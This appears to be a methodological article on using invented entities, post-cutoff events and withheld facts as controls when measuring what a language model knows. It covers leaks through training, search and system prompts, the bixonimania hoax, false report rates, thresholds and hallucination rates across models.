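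*When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?* (2026) requires each pair of text sets to pass such a test before it is used, with limits set before any scoring. The test measures the chance that a classifier ranks a random text from one set above a random text from the other, so 0.5 means it cannot tell the sets apart. Six pairs drawn from different collections scored about 0.95 and failed, while pairs from the same collection scored between 0.48 and 0.54 and passed.

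### When a guess counts as a belief

If the target model leans towards an answer, that answer is one of its beliefs, however it arrived there. An experimenter can check for a leaning by asking the question in several wordings or by comparing the probabilities that the model gives to the possible answers. Suppose the model consistently favours Italy for an invented person with an Italian-sounding name. A method is then accurate if it reports that the model expects the person to be Italian. If it reports that the model knows the person is Italian, the report is false even when the experimenter did assign Italy, because the model has no evidence except the name.

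If the target does not lean toward the guessed answer, the guess came from the method. A verbalizer is also a language model and can infer the same answer from the same name, so when both models would guess correctly, it is hard to tell which one produced the guess. Cases where the target guesses wrongly are more useful. BERT predicted that Daniel Ceccaldi, a French speaker, spoke Italian, so a method that faithfully described BERT's belief would report Italian. A method that reported French would give the correct language but misdescribe BERT's belief.

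Some inferences are strong enough to count as knowledge. Before the 2024 election, a model familiar with American law could know that Congress was due to count the electoral votes on 6 January 2025, and a method that reported this would be correct. The experimenter should leave such questions out of the unknown set. When the answers come from a random draw, the model cannot infer them, so any report that it knows one is an error, even if the reported answer happens to be right.

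## Keeping the answers from leaking

Nobody can reliably guess an answer that an experimenter drew at random from a long list, but a model can still come across it later. The experimenter may publish it, a search tool may find it, or the developer may include it in newer training data or in the model's instructions. Researchers call this contamination. The question then no longer works as a control, because a method that reports the answer is reporting information the model has.

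### An invented disease that spread

Experimenters normally try to keep invented facts away from models, but in early 2024 a Swedish team set out to expose models to one. The team, led by Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, made up an eye disease called bixonimania, which supposedly turns the eyelids pink after too much blue light from screens. According to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*, they described it in two blog posts and two preprints, which are papers posted online before peer review.

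Anyone who read the preprints could tell they were fake. The second, *Bixonimania* (2024), describes a trial on "fifty made-up individuals" and gives the range of blue light as 500 to 700 nanometres, which actually covers green to red. It lists the "Professor Sideshow Bob Foundation for its work in advanced trickery" as its funder. The lead author's name, Lazljiv Izgubljenovic, roughly means "lying loser".

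In April 2024, Microsoft's Copilot called bixonimania "an intriguing and relatively rare condition", Google's Gemini attributed it to excessive blue light, and ChatGPT told users whether their symptoms might fit. In an interview for Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*, Osmanovic Thunström said the chatbots also brought up the name when she described only the symptoms. They first suggested conditions such as conjunctivitis and allergies, then bixonimania after she had ruled those out and mentioned spending a lot of time in front of a screen.

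The disease then appeared in a peer-reviewed medical journal. *Clinical and Dermoscopic Evaluation of Periorbital Melanosis and Its Psychological Impact* (Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra, 2024), published that November, reported on 250 patients with dark circles under their eyes and described bixonimania as an emerging form of the condition. Osmanovic Thunström believes that this mention made the disease look more credible to language models. The journal's editor retracted the article in March 2026. The notice, *Retraction* (2026), cites three irrelevant references, one of them to a "fictitious disease", and records that Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra disagreed. The preprint server withdrew *Bixonimania* eleven days after the retraction.

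Bixonimania, a made-up disease, would have been a good control question at the start of 2024. Like Sherlock Holmes, it doesn't exist, but a model may now have read a lot about it. The hoax has its own Wikipedia article, so a recent model could correctly answer that a Swedish researcher invented the disease.

### Whether the chatbots had learned it or looked it up

Osmanovic Thunström's explanation starts with Common Crawl, a nonprofit archive of web pages that many developers use as training data. She put the word in places that the archive collects, and was surprised when chatbots picked it up because she had expected a filter to keep it out. But training on archived pages is too slow to explain the first answers. The first blog post appeared in mid-March 2024 and chatbots were describing the disease in April, whereas developers usually take months to turn newly collected text into a released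 model. Copilot was part of Microsoft's search engine, Bing, and could use live search results, so the April answers probably came from search, at least for Copilot. Osmanovic Thunström also recalls noticing "immediately" that the models had picked up the blog posts, and she mentions live internet access as one way false information reaches chatbots.

By 2025, the preprints had been online long enough to enter the training data of newer models, and a search tool could still find them. Neither *Smithsonian* nor *Scientific American* reports whether the chatbots were searching the web when they gave their answers, so we can't tell from the published record which of them had learned about the disease in training. An experimenter could have found out by asking the same models again with search switched off. A model that still connected "bixonimania" with blue light would have learned the connection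 in training.

In a known-unknown control, a search result can leak an answer much as training can. It becomes part of the text the model processes, so its content can show up in the model's activations just as a learned fact can. If a verbalizer reports that content, the report is correct in either case. The experimenter can remove search results by switching off the search tool, but can't remove a fact the model has learned.

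### What developers add after pretraining

Tuning after pretraining can teach a model later facts, but such leaks are hard to confirm, as the GPT-4o case from Paleka and colleagues shows. The model first answered that there was no public record of a specific meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping in 2023. After the researchers added one line to its instructions giving its cutoff as November 2023, it answered that the two had met on 15 November at a summit in San Francisco.

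The meeting became official only on 8 November, but the model may have guessed the date from October's rumours. Its reply first refers to a "planned meeting" and then states that the meeting took place. That wording could come from an article written a few days before the meeting or from a guess.

A question about an unplanned event would be more informative. Emmett Shear briefly became OpenAI's chief executive later that November, after the board unexpectedly dismissed Sam Altman. If GPT-4o had named Shear, it probably wouldn't have been guessing. An experimenter can routinely check for leaks by asking all the post-cutoff questions again with a later cutoff in the instructions. More correct answers the second time would suggest a leak, provided that an older model given the same later cutoff doesn't improve as much. An increase in the total number of answers would only show that the model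 had become more willing to answer.

Developers also give their chatbots new facts in the system prompt, the instructions that the model receives before the user's first message. Paleka and colleagues cite a report on the prompt for Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, when the model's cutoff was November 2024. The prompt reportedly included the facts that Donald Trump was the current president and that he was inaugurated on 20 January 2025. It also mentioned restrictions on semiconductor exports in 2025. Post-cutoff questions about these events would not have worked as unknowns in the chatbot, because Claude could have read the answers in its prompt.

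The developer can rewrite the prompt at any time, even after the model's release, so an answer that isn't in the prompt now may be added later.

### Search engines that return the future

Some experiments need search, such as studies of AI agents that do research. Paleka and colleagues found that the date limits of ordinary search engines are unreliable, so limiting the search to pages from before the event may not keep the answer out. They searched for Nihon Hidankyo, the Japanese organisation that won the Nobel Peace Prize in October 2024, and allowed only pages from January to September of that year. One result was dated 14 January but highlighted the prize. This can happen when a page's owner updates it without changing its date, when newer comments or sidebars surround an old article, or when the search engine has the wrong date.

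Search rankings can leak later information even when the pages are correctly dated. When Paleka and colleagues searched for "jan 6" among pages from before 2020, one of the top results explained how the Electoral College works. Few people would have connected that date with American politics before the attack on the Capitol in 2021. A search for "wuhan" among pages from before December 2018 prominently returned the city's Institute of Virology, which became famous only with the pandemic. Paleka and colleagues suspect that the rankings depend on what search engines learned after those dates.

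They suggest searching a stored collection of older pages with either a simple program that matches words or one that uses an older language model. Both are likely to find less than a modern search engine. Another option is to filter out pages that obviously contain later information, but some will get through. The filter can also remove an article whose original version would have pointed the model to the wrong answer, which makes the remaining results more helpful than they would have been at the time.

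### Publishing the questions

Other researchers can only check a control if they can see its questions, but developers collect training data from the websites where researchers publish. The Decoder's *AI search agents often confirm what they already know* describes how researchers at the Harbin Institute of Technology and the Chinese company Xiaohongshu studied tests for AI agents that search the web. They took the search tools away from eleven models to see how much the models could answer from memory, and concluded that scores on such tests depend partly on knowledge absorbed in training. If the questions stay the same, each new generation of models absorbs more of the answers and the test gets easier. The researchers' own test, LiveBrowseComp, uses time-bound questions, which they continually replace.

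Invented facts can spread in this way too, sometimes on purpose. Chang and colleagues (2024) made up the 130 invented entries in *Gaperon*'s pretraining data for an earlier experiment on how models acquire facts. The entries could still serve as unknowns for a model that never trained on them, but the *Gaperon* models may know them. An experimenter who used them as unknowns without checking would record correct reports as errors.

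Publication distorts the result differently when the questions have no answers. Suppose a list of invented names appears online under the title "things that do not exist", and a later model trains on it. The model may then decline to answer questions about those names because it has seen the list, while still making up facts about other invented names. Its lower error rate on the published names makes it look more cautious than it is.

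### Safeguards and their limits

The simplest safeguard is to switch off search. Experimenters can easily confirm that search is off when they run the model on their own computers, but this is harder with a commercial chatbot, which may search without being asked. Switching off search also doesn't prevent the model from using answers it learned in training.

The experimenter should next read the system prompt and save a copy on the day of the test. Many companies also offer access to a model without the chatbot's usual prompt, which is better if the experiment allows it. A published prompt may be incomplete or out of date, and a company can insert text that outsiders never see. Only someone who runs the model themselves can be sure of all the text in its input.

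Each new model needs its own test, even if its name has hardly changed. A result from a model released in February 2024 is not evidence of what its successor knows about bixonimania. If a newer model gets more questions right, it may have learned the answers or become better at guessing, so the guessing baseline needs updating too.

Keeping part of the set private helps to separate these explanations. Suppose an experimenter gives each of 400 invented people a birthplace, drawn at random from 200 towns, and publishes a random half of the list. A later model that has seen neither half should get about one birthplace right in each. If a model instead gets 30 right in the published half and one in the private half, publication is almost certainly the reason. However, outsiders can't check the private half for mistakes or real names. Its questions also reach the developer's servers when the experimenter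 tests a hosted model, and some companies train on users' conversations. For real events, keeping the questions private hides only their wording, because newspapers have already printed the answers.

Researchers can mark the files they do publish with a long random string, like the canaries used in privacy research. Developers can then search their training data for the string and remove every file that contains it. If a model can complete the string, it has almost certainly trained on a marked file. But the string keeps answers out of the training data only if developers filter for it, and they will miss copies without it, such as a question quoted in a paper or blog post. A model that can't complete the string may still have learned the answers published with it.

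The most thorough safeguard is to make new questions for each run. Jung and Gonen designed their name generator partly for this purpose, because a fixed list could eventually turn up in training data. Experimenters still have to check that the new names don't already exist, ideally by searching text as recent as the model's training data. One batch may also be harder than another, so a small change between two runs may reflect the names rather than the models. The method doesn't transfer well to the other kinds of control. Experimenters have to wait for new events to happen, and new withheld facts usually require another round of training to produce a model that knows them.

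### When a correct answer is an alarm

None of these safeguards is complete, so the experimenter also needs a way to detect leaks. Post-cutoff events and withheld facts can help because they have true or assigned answers that the target model should not know. If birthplaces are drawn from 200 towns, a model that knows nothing about them will guess at least one of 100 birthplaces correctly about 39% of the time, so one correct answer is weak evidence of a leak. Three or more correct answers are stronger evidence, because guessing produces them only about 1.4% of the time.

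Once that happens, the experimenter can look for the route. If the correct answers disappear when search is off and the system prompt is empty, the model was reading them from one of those sources. If they remain, the experimenter can check when each answer first became public and, for withheld facts, the records of what went into each training run, since someone may have put a file in the wrong folder. When the route is found, every question exposed to it should be removed, including those the model got wrong, because removing only the correct answers would lower the error rate whether or not anything had leaked.

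Invented entities with no assigned answer don't give this warning of a leak. If a model describes the town of Staakess, there is nothing to compare the description with, so an accurate account of a real Staakess that the existence checks missed would look the same as a fabrication. Copilot's remark that bixonimania is intriguing and rare could apply to almost any made-up disease, so a model could produce it without having read about this one. Gemini's answer about blue light, however, matches a detail that Osmanovic Thunström's team chose and that the name doesn't suggest. Unless the user had already mentioned blue light, that answer must have come from the planted text or from something based on it.

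To detect a leak, an experimenter can assign each invented entity a random answer and store the answers in a private file. If models start to produce those answers, the file has leaked. But this check would not reveal that Staakess is a real place, because a model that had read about the town would give the real facts instead of the answers in the file.

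## Scoring the control and setting a threshold

After preventing guesses and leaks as far as possible, the experimenter runs the elicitation method on the control questions and counts its false knowledge reports. Suppose a method reports knowledge on 45 of 300 control questions and on 150 of 200 questions in the matched known set. How far to trust the method depends on both results, on what counts as a report, and on how much the target model knows about the subject.

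### What counts as a knowledge report

When a method produces free text about invented entities, the simplest rule is to count every answer except an abstention. Jung and Gonen use this rule and have Gemini 2.5 Flash decide whether each answer is an abstention. On 120 sample responses, Gemini agreed with human judges at least as often as any one of four people agreed with the others.

Some answers both abstain and make a claim. Jung and Gonen read 64 abstentions and found that 23 made specific claims about related things, 11 of which included something false. Other answers say no date is available for an invented festival but treat the festival as real. An experimenter can count such answers as abstentions or as claims, but should choose the rule before seeing the results.

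The same rule has to apply to the known questions, including those on which the method reports the wrong answer. Nobody can check the answers to new questions, so the experimenter can only count how often the method reports knowledge. Reports on the known questions have to be counted the same way, with wrong answers counted separately. In the calculations below, a report is therefore "right" if the target model knows the answer, even if the method reports that answer incorrectly.

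A forced-choice method always picks one of the options, so counting every choice would give a report on every question. In their study of activation oracles, Torrielli and colleagues had the verbalizers score each of 20 candidate words. The experimenter can use the top word's share of the total probability as a score and count a report only when that score is above a cut-off.

If only the choices are available, the experimenter can estimate how many correct ones were lucky. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) assumes that a model knows a fraction K of the answers and guesses evenly among the options for the rest:

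accuracy = K + (1 − K) × chance

With four options and 55% accuracy, K is 40%, and the other 15 percentage points come from lucky guesses. If clues in the wording make guessing easier, the measured guessing rate should replace the 25% expected from random guessing.

A confidence number also needs a cut-off, but no cut-off is useful if the number hardly varies. One verbalizer that Torrielli and colleagues tested wrote "100" on essentially every sample. For a truth probe that outputs the probability that a statement is true, the cut-off should apply to the distance from 0.5, because values near 0 and near 1 both indicate that the model has an answer.

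### Why the false report rate needs a hit rate

The hit rate, h, is the share of known questions on which the method reports knowledge. The false report rate, f, is the share of control questions on which it reports knowledge. In the example, h is 150/200, or 0.75, and f is 45/300, or 0.15.

A method that always says "unknown" has a perfect f of 0, but its h is also 0. Less extreme caution also lowers both. Pan, Xu and colleagues point out in *Can LLMs Refuse Questions They Do Not Know?* (2025) that a prompt asking for more caution can raise a model's refusal rate without improving its judgement about which questions to refuse. Jung and Gonen found that the models that abstained most on invented things also tended to abstain more on real ones. Paulhus and colleagues note a similar pattern in people, whose rates of claiming to know made-up items often correlate substantially with their rates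 of claiming to know real ones.

The simplest way to combine the two rates is to subtract them, which gives 0.60 here. Signal detection theory, which Paulhus and colleagues used to score their questionnaire, instead separates how well a method tells known from unknown questions from how readily it reports knowledge. The theory treats each question as producing some amount of evidence, and the method as reporting knowledge when the evidence exceeds a threshold. It assumes that the evidence follows one bell curve for known questions and another, equally wide, for unknown ones. The distance between their centres, in standard deviations, is d-prime:

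d′ = z(h) − z(f) = 0.67 − (−1.04) = 1.71

The function z converts a share into a position on a standard bell curve, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. A method that reports knowledge equally often on both sets has a d-prime of 0. The threshold's position relative to the midpoint between the curves is the criterion:

c = −½ × (z(h) + z(f)) = 0.18

*Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) applies both formulas to language models' decisions about when to act. A positive c means the method is cautious, so this one is slightly cautious.

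The sign of a published c depends on what the paper counts as a hit. *AgentAbstain* (2026) counts abstaining on a task where the model should abstain. Scored that way, the example has a hit rate of 0.85 and a false alarm rate of 0.25. Its d-prime is still 1.71, but c becomes −0.18.

The formula for d-prime also fails when a rate is exactly 0 or 1, because z is then infinite. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) uses a common correction that adds 0.5 to each count and 1 to each total. With this correction, the example method's d-prime would be 3.6 if it had made no false reports on 300 control questions, and 3.8 if it had made none on 600. Because d-prime then depends partly on the number of control questions, the raw counts should appear beside it.

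Pan and colleagues propose another measure of refusals, the rank correlation between a model's probability of refusing a question and its probability of getting it wrong. They estimate it by asking the questions twice and not allowing refusals the second time. When they made five models more or less cautious, this measure changed by 7% on average, compared with 54% for a popular combined score, but for one model it changed by 42%. The measure can't be computed from a control alone, because the model should get nearly all of the control's questions wrong.

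### How many knowledge reports are right

Neither h nor f gives the share of knowledge reports that are right, because that also depends on how many of the questions the target model knows. If it knows 20% of 1,000 questions, the method reports knowledge on 150 of the 200 known ones (200 × 0.75) and 120 of the 800 unknown ones (800 × 0.15). Only 150 of the 270 reports, or 56%, are right. In general:

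share right = (k × h) ÷ (k × h + (1 − k) × f)

where k is the share of questions that the target model knows. For the example method:

| Questions the model knows | Questions on which the method reports knowledge | Reports that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 18% | 21% |
| 10% | 21% | 36% |
| 20% | 27% | 56% |
| 40% | 39% | 77% |
| 80% | 63% | 95% |

The same method is nearly always right on a subject the model knows well and usually wrong on one it hardly knows. Researchers often want to use elicitation methods in the second situation, for example to find one hidden fact among many candidates. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) describes the same problem in content moderation, where false positives cause most of the error when violations are rare.

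### Estimating how much the model knows

The experimenter usually doesn't know k, but can estimate it from the share of new questions on which the method reports knowledge, p. The estimate removes the expected false reports and scales up for the missed knowledge:

k = (p − f) ÷ (h − f)

If the method reports knowledge on 39% of new questions, the corrected share is (0.39 − 0.15) ÷ (0.75 − 0.15), or 40%. The correction changes little here because missed knowledge and false reports nearly cancel out. If the method reported knowledge on only 21% of new questions, the corrected share would be 10%.

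The formula comes from medical testing. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng et al., 2025) applies it to language models that mark other models' answers, and gives a confidence interval that includes the uncertainty in h and f. For 390 reports on 1,000 new questions, the interval runs from 32% to 48%. Even an unlimited number of new questions would only narrow it to about 34% to 46%, because h and f are estimated from just 200 known and 300 control questions. For a fixed total number of known and control questions, the paper's rule gives about 1.2 control questions for every known one here.

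*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable when h is close to f. If h were 0.25 instead of 0.75, an error of one percentage point in p would change the estimate by ten points.

The estimate is negative if p is below f. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) set negative estimates to zero when it used the correction to estimate how often reviewers' comments on scientific papers were similar. For a known-unknown control, such a zero means that the method found no more on the new questions than it would if the model knew none of them, though the model may still know some answers. *Catching One in Five* (2026) points out that if a method reports nothing at all, no reweighting of its reports can recover the true rate.

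### Whether control questions behave like ordinary ones

These calculations assume that the method makes false reports on ordinary unknown questions as often as on control questions, and that its hit rate on the matched known set also applies to the new questions whose answers the model knows. The share of known questions can differ freely between the test and the new questions, as Lee and colleagues show, but the hit rate h and the false-report rate f must stay the same.

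An invented name that sounds odd may make the method more cautious than an ordinary name would, so the measured f of 0.15 may be too low. If f is really 0.25 on ordinary unknown questions, the corrected share in the example falls from 40% to 28%. The matched known set is also biased, because it contains questions the model has been shown to answer, which are probably the ones it knows best. If h is only 0.60 for weaker knowledge and f is still 0.15, the corrected share rises to 53%.

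Jung and Gonen provide some evidence for the assumption about f. Across 64 combinations of model, question type and dataset, abstention rates on invented things correlated at 0.755 with those on rare real things, but only at 0.322 with those on common real things. However, a strong correlation doesn't mean the rates are equal. The correlation could be perfect even if every model abstained 20 percentage points more often on invented things than on rare real ones. Some of the models may also have known some of the rare things.

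The experimenter can test the assumption by using two kinds of control, such as events after the training cutoff and invented people. If f is 0.15 on one and 0.25 on the other, the experimenter should report the corrected share as a range from 28% to 40%.

### Setting a threshold from the control

When a method gives a score, the experimenter can choose how high it must be to count as a report. One way is to decide on an acceptable false report rate, such as 5%, and put the threshold at the 95th percentile of the control scores. Bashari, Sesia and Romano (2025), in *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data*, describe an exact version, which they use to detect things like fraudulent transactions by comparing them with legitimate ones. With control questions in place of the legitimate transactions, each new score gets a p-value:

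p-value = (1 + number of control scores at or above the new score) ÷ (1 + number of control questions)

The method reports knowledge only if the p-value is 0.05 or less. With 200 control questions, at most nine control scores can equal or exceed the new question's score. If the new question is unknown and comes from the same population as the control questions, the chance of a false report is at most 5%, however the scores are distributed. The p-value can reach 0.05 only with at least 19 control questions, and 0.01 only with at least 99. For the verbalizer that always writes "100", every control score ties with every new score, so all the p-values are 1 and the method reports nothing.

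The threshold's false report rate has to be measured on a separate set of questions. The threshold is chosen so that at most nine of the original 200 pass, which would hold even if the scores were random numbers. The 5% limit is also an average over all the sets of 200 that the experimenter might have written, and the threshold from one particular set can easily have an actual false report rate anywhere between about 2.5% and 8%.

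In the example, the experimenter could write 200 further control questions to set the threshold and keep the original 300 for the final test. A stricter threshold also lowers the hit rate. If the two bell curves are a good description of the scores, the choices for a method with a d-prime of 1.71 are:

| False report rate | Hit rate | Reports that are right if the model knows 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | 75% | 56% |
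| 5% | 53% | 72% |
| 1% | 27% | 87% |

The first threshold misses the least, so someone who will check every report by hand may prefer it. Publishing the reports without checking them requires a threshold closer to the last.

### How many questions make a clean result convincing

A method that makes no false reports on 300 control questions may still have a false report rate above zero. If the true rate were 1%, the method would make no false reports about 5% of the time, since 0.99^300 is about 0.05. The 95% upper confidence limit on the rate is therefore about 1%. As a rule of thumb, the limit when there are no false reports is 3 divided by the number of independent questions, so a limit of 0.1% requires about 3,000 questions. A single false report in 300 raises the limit to about 1.6%.

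The usual formula for a confidence interval gives the wrong answer here:

f ± 1.96 × √(f × (1 − f) ÷ n)

When f is 0, the interval has no width, as though the result were certain. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) shows that the formula also does badly in less extreme cases. In simulations with 100 questions, its 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. The paper recommends the Wilson interval or a simple Bayesian one, both available in standard software. The two-sided Wilson interval is 0 to 1.3% for the clean result, and 11% to 19% for the 45 false reports in the example.

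A 1% limit on f gives little reassurance if the target model knows few of the answers. Suppose it knows the answers to 1% of the questions of interest and the method has an h of 0.75. If f is 1%, only 43% of the method's reports are right. A method with that f still has a one in twenty chance of making no errors on the 300 control questions.

### Questions that share a name or a template

These limits assume that the questions are independent. Suppose the 300 control questions are about 60 invented people, with five questions on each. If one invented name resembles a real footballer's, the method may make false reports on all five questions about the invented person.

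*GYROval* (2026) gives a formula from survey sampling for how much this matters:

design effect = 1 + ρ × (questions per group − 1)

Here ρ measures how closely results within a group agree, from 0 (no more than chance) to 1 (always). If ρ is 0.5, the design effect is 3, so the 300 questions provide about as much information as 100 independent ones. The interval around the 15% false report rate then widens from 11–19% to about 9–23%.

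The effect varies a great deal in practice. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, found that allowing for groups tripled the standard error on DROP, which asks several questions about each passage, but raised it by only 10% on RACE-H, another reading test.

A clean result provides no estimate of ρ, because every answer is the same. It is safest to count each invented person as one observation. The upper limit for 60 people is then about 5%, compared with 1% for 300 independent questions. Writing one question about each of 300 people would be better than writing five about each of 60.

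If every question has the form "Where is X?", the result applies only to that wording, however many places the experimenter invents, so it is better to use several templates and report f for each one. Sampling several answers to the same question doesn't add independent evidence. Miller recommends averaging the answers to each question, then calculating the uncertainty across questions.

### What a few known questions do to the score

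Contamination raises the measured false report rate, because the method correctly reports knowledge on some of the control questions. Suppose the true f is 0.05 and h is 0.75, but the target model has learned the answers to 10% of the control questions. The measured rate is:

0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.75 = 0.12

The method's false-positive rate appears more than twice as high as it is. Using the inflated rate of 12% in the correction then makes the target model appear to know less than it does. If the model knows 20% of a new set, the method reports knowledge on 19% of the questions, and the corrected share is (0.19 − 0.12) ÷ (0.75 − 0.12), or 11%.

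A threshold set from the contaminated scores is also too strict. If the scores follow two equal bell curves, a threshold at the 95th percentile of clean control scores gives the hit rate of 75%. Using the 95th percentile of the contaminated scores instead lowers the actual false report rate to 0.7%, but it also lowers the hit rate to 44%. Bashari and colleagues likewise found fewer false alarms and fewer detections on nine datasets with contaminated reference sets.

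The direction of the error depends on whether the contaminated questions score higher or lower than the rest. If the model has learned to decline questions about a published list of invented names, those questions may score lower, which would make the threshold too lenient.

Deleting the highest-scoring control questions removes real errors along with leaked questions. When Bashari and colleagues deleted suspicious items without checking them, false alarms rose above the intended limit. They propose instead to investigate only the highest-scoring items and remove those that don't belong. For a known-unknown control, this could mean checking the 20 highest-scoring questions for leaks.

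### Counting any of many outputs

Some methods produce many outputs for each question, and their users count a success if any output contains the right answer, as with Patchscopes in the Brixuna experiment. Researchers who test reasoning call the resulting score pass@k. *LUMOS* (2026), a study of how knowledge from training data shows up in a model's answers, calculates it from n outputs of which c are correct:

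pass@k = 1 − (ways to choose k outputs from the n − c wrong ones) ÷ (ways to choose k outputs from all n)

If two of 20 outputs are correct, pass@1 is 10% but pass@5 is 45%.

Repeated sampling raises the score for guessing just as much. When there are ten possible countries, 20 random guesses include the right one 88% of the time. *INFUSER* (2026) leaves pure multiple-choice tests out of its pass@k results for this reason. *Transformation-Augmented GRPO for Enhancing Exploration in Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2026) limits k to 32 because a very large k rewards repeated guessing. That limit may suit mathematics problems, which have a great many possible answers, but 32 random guesses among ten countries would include the right one 97% of the time.

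The same inflation affects knowledge reports. Suppose the example method produces five outputs per question, each of which independently reports knowledge with the original probabilities:

| Rule for counting a report | h | f | Reports that are right if the model knows 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| One output reports knowledge | 75% | 15% | 56% |
| Any of five does | 99.9% | 56% | 31% |
| At least three of five do | 90% | 3% | 89% |

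Applying the "any of five" rule to the control questions shows that most of the method's reports would be wrong. An experimenter who looked only at the known set would miss this and conclude that the rule makes the method almost perfect.

The majority rule's advantage depends on the outputs being independent. *Improving Score Reliability of Multiple Choice Benchmarks with Consistency Evaluation* (2025) also requires repeated correct answers, because a model that guesses at random among five options gets ten out of ten right about once in ten million attempts. But a method that always associates Italian-sounding names with Italy will make the same guess in every output. If all five outputs agreed on every question, the majority rule would leave h at 75% and f at 15%.

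## Testing what a model says when asked directly

The simplest elicitation method is to ask the target model a question and read the reply. An experimenter can ask what an invented term such as "levamisole dermatitis" means, whether it exists, or how confident the model is in its answer. A model that handles one of these questions well often fails another, so experimenters have to measure the false report rate separately for each.

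### Why the three questions can disagree

Asking "Does this term exist?" draws attention to the name and offers an easy, safe answer, "no". Asking "What does it mean?" implies that the term exists, so the model has to reject that premise before it can decline to define the term. The model may also be able to build an answer from the words in the name, as with "levamisole dermatitis".

Models are usually asked for a confidence number after they have given an answer. *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) traces the parts of a model that produce this number and finds that they respond to the answer the model has committed to, largely regardless of whether it is right. Substituting a plausible wrong answer changed the stated confidence about as much as substituting the correct one. A high number may therefore mean only that the answer is plausible.

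### Existence questions and questions that assume it

Jung and Gonen used their invented terms and entities to test 21 models without web search. Their hallucination rate is the share of answers that do not abstain, so it is a false report rate. Six small open models answered questions about the whole collection. On average, they failed to abstain on 16.2% of questions about existence, 22.0% about dates, 28.7% about places and 33.4% about meaning.

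Google's Gemma 3 12B raises these averages considerably. It failed on 73.3% of questions across the four types, compared with 7.3% for Llama 3.1 8B. Without Gemma 3, the averages fall to about 10% for existence questions and 23% for meaning questions, so meaning questions still produce about twice as many failures.

Jung and Gonen gave most of the other models a sample of 1,060 terms and 1,200 entities. These four models show how much the pattern varies:

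| Hallucination rate | Existence | Meaning | Date | Place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Invented terms** | | | | |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 14.3% | 26.4% | 0.9% | 3.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.8% | 35.0% | 2.3% | 15.8% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, low reasoning effort | 4.1% | 54.8% | 55.0% | 72.7% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 33.3% | 87.3% | 69.3% | 85.3% |
| **Invented entities** | | | | |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7.4% | 7.9% | 1.3% | 3.7% |
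| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29.3% | 28.6% | 33.3% | 36.2% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, low reasoning effort | 4.7% | 61.5% | 56.2% | 80.4% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 47.5% | 86.0% | 77.3% | 85.2% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted 30 invented terms as real but explained the meaning of 371. It therefore explained at least 341 terms that it did not accept as real in another reply. The gap disappears for invented entities, such as festivals and elections, because Gemini accepted far more of them as real.

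The presupposition that a term exists can't fully explain the failures, because date questions presuppose it too, yet Llama 3.1 8B failed on fewer of them than on existence questions. Jung and Gonen suggest the range of plausible answers matters. In their tests, models failed more often on questions about a term's etymology, applications and related concepts, which almost any fluent paragraph can appear to answer, than on questions about its date or place.

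The wording of the names probably affects failure rates too. "Melbourne Screams Short Film Festival" suggests a city but not a year, and for entities, every model in the published breakdown failed more often on place questions than on date questions. Models infer some of these answers from the words in the name, as they do with some explanations of terms like "levamisole dermatitis". The scoring counts such a guess as an abstention if the model states it cautiously, but as a hallucination if the model states it as fact.

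Abstentions can also contain false claims. Jung and Gonen read 64 abstentions and found false claims in 11. In one example, Qwen 3 8B doubted that there had been a "Delta Air train crash", then described a Delta plane grounded in 2017 because of a train derailment near Atlanta's airport. The reply correctly abstains on the invented crash, but an experimenter who took the rest of it as evidence of the model's knowledge would be misled.

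### Size, specialisation and reasoning

Larger models were not consistently better. In the Qwen 3 family, failures generally became less common as size increased from 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, then rose at 32 billion. On place questions about entities, the failure rate was 33.3% at 1.7 billion, 16.1% at 14 billion and 43.1% at 32 billion. Between the 8- and 70-billion-parameter Llama models, failures on existence questions about terms fell from 14.3% to 10.9%, while failures on meaning questions rose from 26.4% to 50.9%. Testing only existence questions would therefore have made the larger Llama look safer.

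Training on a specialist subject had mixed effects. MedGemma 4B, a medical version of Gemma 3 4B, failed on 47.2% of questions about invented medical terms, compared with 90.1% for the general model. But a biomedical version of Mistral 7B failed more often than the original (76.0% against 66.8%), and so did a legal version on legal terms (89.7% against 63.8%).

Reasoning models, which write out a line of thought before answering, failed more than most others on questions that assume the thing asked about exists. But more reasoning doesn't necessarily make a given model worse. Raising the reasoning effort of GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, from low to medium lowered its measured failure rate for every question type. For questions about places associated with invented terms, the rate fell from 72.7% to 43.9%.

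That drop is less certain than it looks, because Jung and Gonen counted only finished answers. At medium effort, the model often reached its length limit while still reasoning, and it finished only 24.5% of the place questions about terms. The evidence is firmer for meaning questions about terms, 80.5% of which the model finished. Even if every unfinished reply to those had become a fabrication, the rate would have been 52.5%, still below the 54.8% at low effort. None of the other seven comparisons would still show a drop under that assumption.

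The assumption is probably too harsh, though. *Refusing the Impossible*, the benchmark of impossible coding requests, reports that when another reasoning model, MiniMax-M2.7, made a second attempt at nine unfinished replies, six became refusals. At high effort, GPT-OSS-20B finished fewer than 5% of the questions that assume their subject exists, too few for a comparison.

### Telling caution from knowledge

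The models that abstained most in Jung and Gonen's tests were also more cautious about real things. In *HalluLens*, Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025) found much the same relationship in 13 models from 2024. They made up 8,000 names of animals, plants, bacteria and medicines by mixing words from real names, and had language models invent 1,950 businesses, events and products. Their requests are all worded as if the named thing exists, such as "Can you describe the printer from the JetPrintIMIO brand?"

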